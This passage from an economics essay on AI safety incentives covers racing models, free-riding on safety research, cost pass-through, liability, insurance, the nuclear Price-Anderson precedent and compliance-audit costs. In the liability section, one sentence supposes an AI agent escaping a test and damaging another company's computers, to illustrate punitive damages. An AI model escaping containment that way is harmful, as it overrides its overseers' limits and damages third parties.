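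The provider's work has the advantage of benefiting every buyer. With enough buyers, the provider may do so much that the firms do none of their own. Until then, each firm cuts its own work by as much as the provider adds, so the firms save money but the final products are no safer.

This substitution also affects regulation. An audit that sets a minimum safety level for the provider's model makes final products safer only if the minimum is higher than the level the firms would reach anyway. A minimum for the final products works directly, but if it is too strict, some firms will stop using the model. Fines increase b, the accident costs that training can reduce, and with β at 1, doubling b raises the safety level by 41 percent. A subsidy that halves the price of data has the same effect on safety, but taxpayers pay for it, and it increases profits, whereas fines reduce them. If the subsidy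 goes to the provider while the firms still do some of their own training, it saves the firms money without making their products safer.

Tsoy assumes that regulators enforce these rules perfectly and that all firms have the same costs. Equal costs mean that one level of safety suits every firm. In reality a bank would want more safety than a games company, and a minimum that the bank would exceed anyway could ruin the games company. The provider behaves in much the same way when Tsoy lets firms differ, so the main results don't seem to depend on firms being alike.

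They depend more on the assumption that accidents hurt the firm whose product fails. Market welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, so firms could exceed the level in the last column and still do too little. Adding this harm usually strengthens the case for safety. But safer products cost less to supply and sell more, so if training can't prevent most of the harm, the extra sales may cause more accidents. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that safety training doesn't make the model less useful.

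### When rivals race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman reach the opposite conclusion about rivalry. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth zero to everyone.

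If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε improves its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s·e more than letting another team win. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and the loss are equal when

s·e/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(e·n)

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If enmity between the two teams falls by half, they take every precaution and the risk disappears.

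Several assumptions separate this race from the supply chain.

| | Tsoy | Armstrong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What safety costs | Money | A worse position in the race |
| Who loses when a product fails | The firm that sells it | Every team |
| What success brings | More sales | Up to the whole prize |
| Type of failure | Frequent, limited accidents | A single disaster |

Rivalry improves safety most reliably when a safer product is also a better one. Making developers bear the losses from their own disasters may not be enough. In the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), an unsafe developer loses its own gains in a disaster, and its rivals are unharmed. It may still take the risk, because skipping precautions saves money and lets it move faster.

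Armstrong and colleagues also found that disaster can become more likely when teams know more about each other's capabilities or their own. With two teams, full enmity and μ at 2, neither team takes any risk if all capabilities are unknown. The chance of disaster is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability. It rises to 42 percent if both teams know both capabilities, because a team that sees a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

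The apparent case against openness between developers depends on the teams choosing only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. If each can see what the other is doing, a firm that slows down can expect its rival to respond. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while, one can build a lead before the other notices, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Frontier developers adjust their plans constantly, so this model seems to fit them better than one with a single choice.

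Even with good information, self-interest supports restraint only when the danger is great. In this model disaster ends both firms' profits, and nothing else about it matters to them. The two firms do better by slowing to the pace of safety research together than by racing together if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

where λ is the effective yearly rate of disaster when they race, and g is the speed of safety progress relative to the fastest possible development. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. If α − β is 40 percent a year and g is one half, slowing down together pays only when the rate of disaster is at least 20 percent a year. Few people would accept such a risk to their lives for the sake of two companies' profits.

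Above that rate, the problem becomes trust. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh show that when risk is high, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops too. They cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused. If firms learn of each other's decisions too slowly, or think a rival might never stop, both may continue until a disaster occurs. Learning of those decisions faster doesn't always help, because it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

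*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines how much of the problem comes from the contest for the prize and how much from harm that falls on others. It uses a version of the earlier compute model with three developers. When they race, they reach the model's final level of AI in the same 18 months, with the same 75 percent probability of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would extend this to 69 months and lower the probability to 4.1 percent. Removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90 percent of the gap if Gan removes it before the other cause, or 65 percent on average over both orders. With a starting risk of 25 percent, the average is 44 percent.

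In that model, more safety work is a poor substitute for slower development. If every developer had to devote 25 percent of its compute to safety but could still choose its own pace, the probability of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 53.6 percent. However, Gan assumes that racing developers put half of their compute into capability research and sets how strongly the prize motivates them to match, so the prize's importance is partly built into the model.

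In most of these models, safety gets worse when there are more developers or bigger prizes. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a certain market size, firms race even though they can expect success to leave them worse off.

### Which kind of market is AI?

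*Demand for LLMs* (2025), a study of customers on the model marketplace OpenRouter, found that models differ in kind as well as in quality, so a company without the most capable model can still attract customers and charge more than its costs. Critics of the race metaphor on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, add that AI products have few of the network effects that could lock in an early leader. Both points suggest that being first is worth less than models of an AI race assume.

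Developers may still behave as if it were large. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and that frontier developers will have to earn a profit on that investment. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that has long campaigned on catastrophic risk, judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause at specified danger levels. Weaker promises are what the racing models predict, but they don't prove that rivalry was the cause. The pauses of 2026 are evidence that competition doesn't rule out restraint altogether.

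Falling behind may push developers toward unsafe choices more than competition itself does. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants responded to their opponent's previous choice, and that those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. The experiment was a simplified game and doesn't show how a company's board would behave, but it suggests that today's most cautious developer may become less cautious if it loses its lead.

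Both kinds of model may be accurate, but for different harms. A developer has good commercial reasons to stop a chatbot from inventing a refund policy, because customers will complain about it and some will leave. But preventing a rare disaster takes time that a rival could use to get ahead, and customers can't see that it worked.

### Free-riding on safety research

Published safety research is another case where the developer that pays gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a project costs $20 million and would save each of five developers $8 million. It would save them $40 million in total, but a developer that paid for it alone would lose $12 million. If all five contributed $4 million, each would be $4 million better off. But a developer that let the other four cover the cost would keep the full $8 million, so each has a reason not to contribute.

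Developers can also free-ride on each other's experience, by learning from accidents that the first company pays for. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can make firms release AI too early, to get the advantage of being first, or too late, because they are waiting to learn from a rival's experiment.

Companies publish safety research even though competitors can use it, and there are several plausible commercial reasons. Publishing can help with hiring, because researchers may prefer an employer that lets them publish. Outsiders can find flaws in a published method before attackers do. Publication also gives customers and regulators something to check, and a company may benefit if a method it invented becomes standard. Competitors still have to adapt the method to their own models, which takes time and money.

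A developer that thinks only of its profits should be more willing to share methods that reduce the risk of catastrophe than methods that make its product more reliable, because a catastrophe at one developer could ruin the others. Suppose a safety method lowers the probability of catastrophe at each developer that uses it by 0.1 percentage points, and a catastrophe at any of them would wipe out a company worth $1 trillion. That company gains $1 billion in expected value by using the method itself, and about $2 billion more if two rivals adopt it, even if they pay nothing. An ordinary accident at a rival, such as an embarrassing mistake by its chatbot, may instead bring the company new customers.

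Publishing capability research would go further. In Gan's model, if every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan points out that real releases are late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals can read them too. The critics on Lawfare argue that AI knowledge already leaks quickly. If so, a lead is worth less than developers think, but a developer that slows down may also see others copy its work and carry on.

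### How much customers pay through higher prices

A developer that pays for safety work may recover some of the cost from customers. In a competitive market, the share that buyers pay is

buyers' share = E_s / (E_s + E_d)

where E_s is the supply elasticity, the percentage by which sellers increase output when the price rises by 1 percent. E_d is the demand elasticity, the percentage by which buyers cut their use in response to the same rise. Whichever side can adjust less easily bears more of the cost. If a filter adds $1 to the cost of some amount of use, with E_s at 1 and E_d at 3, the price rises by 25 cents and the developer absorbs the other 75.

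*State of AI* (2026), which also uses data from OpenRouter, reports that prices 10 percent lower are associated with 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. If we interpret this as a demand elasticity, it is about 0.06, and customers would pay 94 percent of the cost with an elasticity of supply (E_s) of 1.

The figure may understate how strongly customers react to price, because it compares different models rather than the same model at different prices. Claude Sonnet 4 cost about 13 times as much per token as Gemini 2.0 Flash, and customers used both heavily. If better models cost more and also attract more customers, their quality hides some of the effect of price. *Demand for LLMs* notes that measuring this effect requires price changes within a single model. The table therefore includes much higher price elasticities.

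| Demand elasticity | Buyers' share if supply elasticity is 0.1 | If it is 1 | If it is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 63% | 94% | 99% |
| 1 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 3 | 3% | 25% | 77% |

A developer short of computing power can't easily serve more customers, and scarcity already keeps its price high, so a new safety cost mostly reduces its profit. As more data centres open, supply will become more flexible and more of the cost should reach customers.

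The share of the cost that buyers pay also depends on how many developers face it. If one company adds an expensive safeguard, its customers can switch to a rival, so demand for its model is elastic. If every company has to add the safeguard, customers can avoid the higher price only by using less AI, so demand is less elastic. Suppose the elasticity of supply is 1, and the elasticity of demand is 3 for one company's model and 0.5 for AI as a whole. Buyers would then pay 25 percent of the cost of a voluntary measure and 67 percent of the cost of a universal one. A developer may therefore lose less from a rule that binds everyone than from doing the same work voluntarily.

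The formula applies to costs that rise with use, such as filters and monitoring. One-off research doesn't change the cost of serving the next customer, so in the short run investors are more likely to pay for it through lower profits. The formula also assumes that no seller can set the market price. Frontier developers have some power over their prices, and could pass on more or less of their costs to customers than the formula predicts.

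In Tsoy's supply chain, if a regulator moves part of the existing liability for accidents from the firms to the provider, the provider raises its fee to pass the full cost back to them. Everyone's profits and safety spending stay the same. The firms can in turn charge their own customers more, so someone who has never bought access to an AI model may help pay for its safety, for example through the price of a holiday.

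### What customers pay without seeing a bill

Customers bear some of the burden through worse service. At the 0.05 percent refusal rate that Anthropic reported for its newer filter, a business that makes a million requests a month would have 500 refused. If each refusal takes $5 worth of an employee's time, the business loses $2,500 a month. A biology company that makes as many requests but has one in 20 refused would lose $250,000.

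A developer can reduce wrongful refusals by paying for better filters. A cheap filter that refuses too much hurts customers instead, and the developer has a reason to fix it only if those customers complain or leave.

Restricted access can be a larger burden. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers screen users so that only trusted people can use some models, and may release a model in stages, starting with a small group. A large company can complete the checks and wait for approval. Independent researchers and small foreign firms may struggle to prove they are trustworthy, and then lose the benefit of the model even if they would have used it safely. Staged release also gives the first customers an advantage over competitors who have to wait.

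Storing conversations lets a developer investigate misuse, as Anthropic did after its filter failed, but it reduces customers' privacy. Stored data can leak, and a hospital or law firm may be unable to send confidential records to a service that keeps them. Such customers have to pay for legal advice, remove sensitive details or choose another product.

Customers who find these burdens too heavy can turn to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Mistral, a French developer of such models, told Axios that its customers can build in the specific safety controls they need. That may suit a hospital that wants to keep its records on its own computers. But people who want to misuse a model can leave the controls out, so a strict developer may lose legitimate customers without preventing misuse.

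## Liability and insurance

A court can make a developer compensate the people it has injured. In the previous section's terms, this liability raises θ, the share of the harm that the developer bears. The size of the increase depends on what victims have to prove and whether the developer can pay.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence law, a developer pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. In theory, care is reasonable if another dollar of precaution would prevent less than a dollar of harm. According to Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), courts in practice mostly compare the defendant with the rest of its industry. Trout works for a company that insures AI products, though the company didn't fund the research.

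Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. US law applies this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples, and compares frontier AI development to them.

Suppose a model might cause an accident that does $100 million of harm, and most of the industry spends $1 million on preventing such accidents. The figures in the table are invented.

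| Safety spending | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| $1 million | 5% | $5 million | $6 million | $1 million |
| $3 million | 2% | $2 million | $5 million | $3 million |
| $5 million | 1% | $1 million | $6 million | $5 million |

Under strict liability, the developer does best by spending $3 million, which is also best for society. Under negligence, it spends $1 million, because a developer that matches industry practice owes nothing. If the court required $3 million of care regardless of industry practice, the developer would spend that much under negligence too. Victims would still bear the remaining $2 million of expected harm, which the developer bears under strict liability.

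Strict liability is easier for a judge to apply, because the judge has to establish who caused the harm but not how much care was appropriate. This is an advantage for AI, since developers know far more than any court about which precautions work. But a developer pays for all the harm its product does and collects only part of the benefit, so it may hold back a product that would have done more good than harm.

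### Where liability fails

Suppose only half of the harm in the example leads to a successful claim. Under strict liability, spending $1 million would then cost the developer $3.5 million in total, and spending $3 million would cost it $4 million. The developer would choose to spend $1 million, as it does under negligence.

Victims may fail to prove their case because several companies' AI agents interacted and nobody can tell which one caused the loss. They may also learn of the harm too late. Asbestos injured workers in the 1950s and 1960s, but the largest lawsuits came decades later, when some of the companies responsible may no longer have existed.

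Another gap in liability is harm spread over many people. A flaw that costs 50 million people $10 each does $500 million of damage, but hardly anyone would sue over $10. Lawyers can combine small claims, but only if the victims know that someone has harmed them. Trout's example is the decline of American newsrooms. Online advertising, social media algorithms and changing business models all contributed, so no reader could say whom to sue.

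A company also can't pay more than it has. A developer with $50 million of assets would pay at most half of a $100 million judgment, so it too would spend only $1 million on prevention. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Trout cites studies of environmental accidents which found that limited assets made companies less careful and that compulsory insurance helped.

Trout thought in 2025 that an unexpected liability of $20 billion could bankrupt many AI start-ups, and possibly OpenAI, but not Microsoft or Alphabet. Anthropic has since raised $81 billion and reached a market value of about $1.3 trillion, so it could probably survive a $20 billion judgment. It could not pay for a catastrophe that caused trillions of dollars of harm, and its market value would probably collapse after one.

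Trout doubts that a lack of assets is the main problem for the largest developers. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't behave differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, because the race for market share and their own optimism influence them more. If that guess is right, larger damages alone may change less than the table suggests.

### Making developers pay for disasters no court could compensate

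If a disaster killed most people or destroyed the legal system, nobody could collect damages, so the threat of a lawsuit gives developers no reason to prevent it. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large to compensate. He proposes that developers pay for this risk in advance, through punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) when their systems cause smaller accidents.

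In a simplified version of the idea, the punitive award is

U / q

where U is the expected harm from disasters that no one could compensate, and q is the chance that the system first causes a smaller accident that reaches court. Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 10 million people. At $10 million a life, U is $100 million. If q is 10 percent, the award is $1 billion. The developer has a 10 percent chance of paying it, so its expected payment is $100 million, the same as U. Halving the risk of disaster would save it $50 million, provided the court recognised the improvement.

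According to Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, current US law prevents this by usually requiring proof of negligence and tightly limiting punitive damages. Weil would change both. A Harvard College (2026) announcement of his February talk adds compulsory liability insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

Developers might learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a disaster any less likely. The public would then lose the warning those accidents provide, while the danger remained. Weil accepts that this could happen, and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the small accident would also have reduced the larger risk. If an AI agent escaped from a test and damaged another company's computers, the award could be high, because better isolation would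 help prevent both that kind of accident and a disaster. If a chatbot invented a refund policy, the customer would get only ordinary compensation.

This method targets the incentive better but gives the court a much harder job. If one expert witness puts the chance of disaster at one in a million and another at one in a thousand, the award in the example could be $1 billion or $1 trillion. The method also depends on smaller accidents happening first, because a developer whose system caused a disaster without one would never be taken to court.

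Weil says most of his critics doubt either that AI poses catastrophic risks or that legislators would adopt his plan, and that few dispute the plan on its merits if the risks are real. But the governance researchers van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung think liability should mainly fill gaps until regulators write proper rules. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil replies that liability directly addresses the central problem of developers imposing risks on other people. It also lets developers look for the cheapest precaution, whereas a rule-maker has to know in advance what works. For the largest risks, though, liability does this only if courts can estimate U reasonably well.

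### How insurers can make developers safer

An insurer agrees to pay a company's damages in return for a premium. This makes compensation more certain, but it can also make the company less careful because someone else will pay, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer does enough to offset this effect.

An insurer begins with underwriting, which means deciding whether to accept a risk and on what terms. Car insurers can use decades of accident records, but no such records exist for rare AI disasters, so an insurer must model how one might happen or rely on rough indicators, such as the size of the company and the industries that use its products.

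It then sets the premium:

premium = p·M / ℓ

where p is the chance of a claim, M is the payment and ℓ is the loss ratio, the share of premiums that goes on claims. Trout gives 40 to 60 percent as a typical target. With ℓ at 50 percent, insuring the $100 million accident in the earlier table would cost $10 million for a developer that spends $1 million on safety and $4 million for one that spends $3 million. The more careful developer saves $6 million in premiums by spending $2 million more on safety. If the insurer can't tell the two apart, it has to charge them the same, and the extra care saves the developer nothing.

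An insurer that can't measure a developer's risk precisely can still require a deductible or particular precautions. Cyber insurers often require multi-factor authentication, and an AI insurer might similarly require protection against hidden instructions that hijack an AI agent.

Insurers can use inspections to check whether customers are meeting the terms of their policies. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, who inspect power plants and adjust premiums according to what they find. In one US study, drivers who let their car insurer monitor them became 30 percent safer. But those who volunteered were already safer than average, so the result may not apply to reckless drivers or companies.

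An insurer investigates each claim and can refuse to pay if the customer broke the terms. But it also has a reason to help the customer avoid liability. Trout cites research showing that some cyber insurers hire lawyers who bury damaging information, which reduces claims but makes future harm more likely. Strict liability reduces the incentive to hide evidence of carelessness, because the customer is liable whether or not it was careless.

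Trout concludes that insurers are most likely to reduce harm when they cover rare, large accidents that hurt people other than the customer. Companies already have commercial reasons to prevent frequent product failures. It also helps if the insurer specialises in one industry and has a few large customers, since studying each customer is then worth the expense. People in the industry told him that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones.

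Frontier AI has only a few large developers, but the technology changes quickly and criminals can misuse it, which makes losses harder to predict. Insurers have a mixed record with unfamiliar disasters. They have covered nuclear accidents profitably for decades, but the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the business closures of the Covid-19 pandemic caught them unprepared. Trout argues that this is because insurers can price a danger they have recognised, even with poor data, but not one they haven't thought of. Cyber insurance seems to support this explanation, since insurers paid out only 32.4 percent of premiums in 2017, despite two major attacks that year. But cyber policies also exclude many catastrophic losses, so insurers did well partly because others bore the worst risks.

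### Why insurers may underfund safety research

Insurers have the same free-rider problem as developers. Suppose a $20 million research project would reduce claims by $50 million across the industry. If five insurers have equal shares of the market, the one that pays for the research saves only $10 million. Its rivals can use the results to offer its customers lower premiums. Customers who have become safer may even stop buying insurance.

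An insurer that covered the whole industry would save the full $50 million. Trout cites evidence that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses, for example in Swiss housing insurance. Under negligence, though, a monopoly insurer could have an incentive not to fund research that raises the industry's standard of care, because a higher standard makes it easier for victims to win against any customer that falls behind. Trout therefore prefers strict liability here too. He also doesn't expect insurers to pay for new ways of building AI that have no bearing on their customers' existing products.

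A single insurer could be either a mutual, which its customers own and which returns any surplus to them, or a joint underwriting association, in which several insurance companies share a risk that none of them wants to take alone. Trout would require frontier developers to carry a minimum of about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, encourage them to form a mutual, and threaten to set up a joint underwriting association if they didn't. He expects a mutual to charge less and spend more on prevention. It could also borrow engineers from its members.

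Either body could pay for research out of premiums. A mutual of five developers could fund the previous section's $20 million project by adding $4 million to each member's premium, and because membership would be compulsory, no developer could leave the cost to the others.

Premiums alone would probably do little to slow a developer down. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6 to 10 percent of the amount covered for a policy of a few hundred million dollars. At 8 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost $160 million a year, less than a day's revenue for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. Halving that premium would save $80 million, a tenth of the revenue that a six-week delay deferred in the earlier illustration. If the law barred developers from operating without cover, an insurer's power to refuse it would matter much more.

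Trout would not let developers use captives, insurers that a company owns and that cover only that company, because a captive is unlikely to refuse to cover its parent. Members of a mutual might also vote for easy conditions, so Trout would require the insurer to have a high rating for financial strength. Five developers would still be a very small pool. If one disaster led to a $2 billion claim against each of them, the mutual would owe $10 billion, more than twelve years of premiums at $160 million per developer per year.

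### The nuclear precedent

In the early days of nuclear power, no insurer would cover a plant. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 addresses this by dividing the cost of an accident into layers. The statute, as published by OpenJurist, requires owners of large reactors to buy as much private liability insurance as they can get and to join a plan that collects further premiums after an accident. American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance* gives the limit on private coverage as $500 million per site.

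The table applies the current amounts reported by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, to a hypothetical accident that causes $100 billion of damage.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurer of the damaged plant | $0.5 billion |
| Premiums collected after the accident | The owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, up to $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of up to 5 percent | The same owners, about $7.9 million per reactor | $0.75 billion |
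| Everything above the cap | No one in advance | $83.7 billion |

Congress would have to decide whether to provide more relief. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the law doesn't specify where that money would come from. Victims would bear the loss unless Congress acted, in which case taxpayers probably would. Because the owners' liability ends at the cap, their accounts leave out more than four-fifths of the harm in this example.

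Even the money below the cap would arrive slowly, because owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor a year. That is about $2.3 billion a year across all reactors, so collecting the full second layer would take more than six years. No US accident has yet caused enough damage to need it.

The second layer gives every owner a financial reason to care about safety at other plants, but that wasn't enough by itself. Congress added the layer in 1975, and Trout points out that the owners set up an effective safety body only after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The plant already had private liability insurance when the accident happened. Since then, owners have also had a mutual insurer, which covers only members of the safety body and uses the safety body's inspections to set premiums. Trout considers the result unusually effective but gives part of the credit to the government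 regulator, which can take away a plant's licence.

AI developers could copy the layers, but fewer companies would share the cost. Five developers would each have to promise $3 billion to match the $15 billion second layer. They could afford it, since $3 billion is a little over two weeks of Anthropic's revenue. But a disaster that ruined confidence in AI could reduce the income of all five just as the payments fell due.

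### What AI insurance covers

In 2025, insurance brokers expected ordinary business policies to pay for most of the AI failures seen so far, such as false answers and copyright violations. Few of these policies mentioned AI. Insurers could argue that they had never agreed to cover it, but courts tend to interpret unclear wording in the customer's favour. Trout describes these kinds of cover:

| Policy | AI losses it might cover |
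|---|---|
| Technology errors and omissions | A client sues because an AI agent gave wrong information or put a bug in its code |
| Commercial general liability | A physical product that contains an AI agent injures someone or damages property |
| Cyber | An AI agent creates a security flaw or makes a data breach worse, though few cyber policies would pay for this |
| Specialist AI insurance | Small and medium-sized failures of an AI product |

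The specialist insurers included the established companies Chubb and Munich Re and start-ups such as Armilla AI, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (Trout's employer). Other insurers were adding AI exclusions to their policies. In November 2025, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, was about to introduce exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A business that wants AI cover may increasingly have to buy it separately.

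None of the products Trout describes covers catastrophic harm. He is almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Policies also limit the payment for each error. If one error leads to 50 lawsuits and the limit is $5 million per error, the insurer pays at most $5 million in total.

Insurers are unlikely to offer more catastrophe cover without government pressure. Trout expects that even if the law required it, few if any would offer a single developer much more than $500 million. For smaller amounts, they might charge 6 to 10 percent of the amount covered, well above the usual 0.3 to 3 percent for technology errors and omissions insurance.

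If an AI disaster did $1 trillion of harm and its developer could raise $100 billion by selling everything it owned, the other $900 billion would fall on the victims, or on taxpayers if the government stepped in. Trout estimates that any company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial insurance, which would cover 2 percent of the harm.

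## The cost of regulation and audits, and who pays the auditor

Regulators can require precautions before an accident, whereas lawsuits and insurance claims mostly follow one. Developers then face four kinds of cost. They pay for paperwork, such as written policies, risk reports and registration, for the testing it describes, and for a third-party audit of both. They may also have to change the model, its safeguards or its release date in ways they would not have chosen.

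The changes that regulation requires can cost far more than the rest of compliance. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites an estimate that quality rules account for 23 percent of the cost of concrete in nuclear plants and 41 percent of the cost of steel. Most published estimates for AI rules count only the hours that staff spend on forms, so they would leave out costs of this kind.

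### What the EU study priced

Much of the debate about cost goes back to a study the European Commission ordered before it proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) estimated what the law's requirements would cost for an AI system that costs €170,000 to develop, if it were classed as high-risk.

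| Requirement | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Checking the training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 |
| Setting up a quality-management system | €193,000 to €330,000 |
| Maintaining that system each year | €71,400 |

The first five items add up to about €29,300, or 17 percent of the development cost. A quality-management system, a company's set of procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products, costs more than the AI system itself, but a company needs only one. If it sells ten high-risk products, the set-up cost is €19,300 to €33,000 per product. A maker of medical devices probably has such a system already. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warned in 2021 that a small firm with one high-risk product could pay up to €400,000. Most of that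 sum was for the quality-management system, so the warning applies only to firms that don't already have one.

The Commission's own proposal for the law used much lower figures of €6,000 to €7,000 for compliance and another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Neither set came from companies' records, because no company had yet had to comply.

These estimates suit a program that sorts job applications or scores borrowers, but they are little help in estimating frontier developers' costs. The study didn't price the duties for the most powerful general-purpose models because legislators added them after the Commission's proposal, which predated ChatGPT. The 17 percent can't be scaled up either. Applied to the $5.93 billion that Anthropic spent on computing for training, research and internal use in half a year, it would give about $1 billion, but documenting a large model doesn't cost thousands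 of times as much as documenting a small one. Testing for dangerous abilities and protecting the weights may well cost more than the 17 percent would suggest, but the study contains no evidence either way.

### Estimates from officials and from chatbots

Official estimates in the United States are no firmer. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, compares several of them with chatbot estimates. Rinehart asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as a compliance officer and estimate the hours a company would need to comply.

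| Rule | Official hours, first year | Claude | Grok | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California privacy risk assessment | 120 | 400 to 580 (range for Claude and Grok together) | See Claude | 90 to 250 |
| Reports to the Commerce Department on advanced AI models | 333 | 1,140 | 380 | 280 |

Rinehart concludes that officials systematically underestimate the burden, but the evidence for this is weak. A chatbot playing a compliance officer has no experience of the work, and its answer depends on the wording of the prompt. The three chatbots also learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three companies would be. They also disagree about the first year. ChatGPT's range for California includes the official figure, and its estimate for the federal rule is below the official one. Rinehart himself calls all the estimates "heroic".

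Rinehart's totals in dollars need particular care because they seem to be about ten times too high, probably from a misplaced decimal point. The official study estimated that the California assessments would cost $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year. That comes to at most about $770 million over ten years, but Rinehart gives $4 billion to $7 billion. His totals for California's rules on automated decisions are also about ten times what the official inputs imply.

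His claim that official figures are poor is better supported. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found one paperwork estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. Errors in both directions suggest that agencies are guessing rather than consistently underestimating.

The dispute hardly matters for a frontier developer. The Commerce Department's proposed rule would have applied to at most 15 companies, those with the most powerful models or computing clusters. At 1,140 hours, Claude's estimate and the highest, and the $148 an hour that Rinehart gives for outside cybersecurity consultants, each company would have paid about $169,000. Anthropic earned that much every 80 seconds in the third quarter of 2026. The same bill could be a serious problem for a company with twenty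 employees, so it matters a lot which companies a rule covers.

### How far automation could lower the bill

O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI to take over much of this compliance work. An AI agent could follow changes in the law, draft transparency reports, run standard safety tests, look for flaws in another model and answer a regulator's letters. But it couldn't physically guard a data centre, and it wouldn't remove the cost of a rule that makes a developer withhold a model.

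The saving from AI therefore depends on how much of the compliance cost goes to each item. A hypothetical developer might pay $1 million for paperwork, $5 million for testing, $3 million for an outside audit and $20 million for required changes. If AI cuts the cost of paperwork by 90 percent and of testing by half, the total falls from $29 million to $25.6 million, a 12 percent saving. A small firm whose only compliance cost is paperwork would save 90 percent.

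The paper also proposes "automatability triggers", under which a rule takes effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. This would protect start-ups from rules that arrive too early. But a frontier model that can run its own safety tests and write them up may already have the abilities the rule was meant to control. The public would go without the rule while those abilities developed.

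Cheap reports may also be uninformative. thezvi notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept a separate one for its own decisions. If a company can meet the law with a document that doesn't guide its behaviour, automation only makes that document cheaper, and someone else still has to check what the company does.

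### What the audit laws require

Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to the law firm Cooley. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, but it doesn't require an audit. Both states make large developers pay assessments that support the administration of the law, so in New York, developers help fund the office within the state's Department of Financial Services that oversees them.

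In Congress, Representative Jay Obernolte's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create two tiers of outside checking.

| Law or bill | Developers covered | Outside check | Who hires the checker | What developers pay the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, from 2028 | Revenue above $500 million a year | Annual audit | The developer | Assessments for administration |
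| New York, from 2027 | Revenue above $500 million a year | None | No one | Assessments for administration |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Annual audit | The developer | A fee that covers only registration |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | The annual audit, plus a licensed verifier that reports at least every six months | The developer | The same fee |

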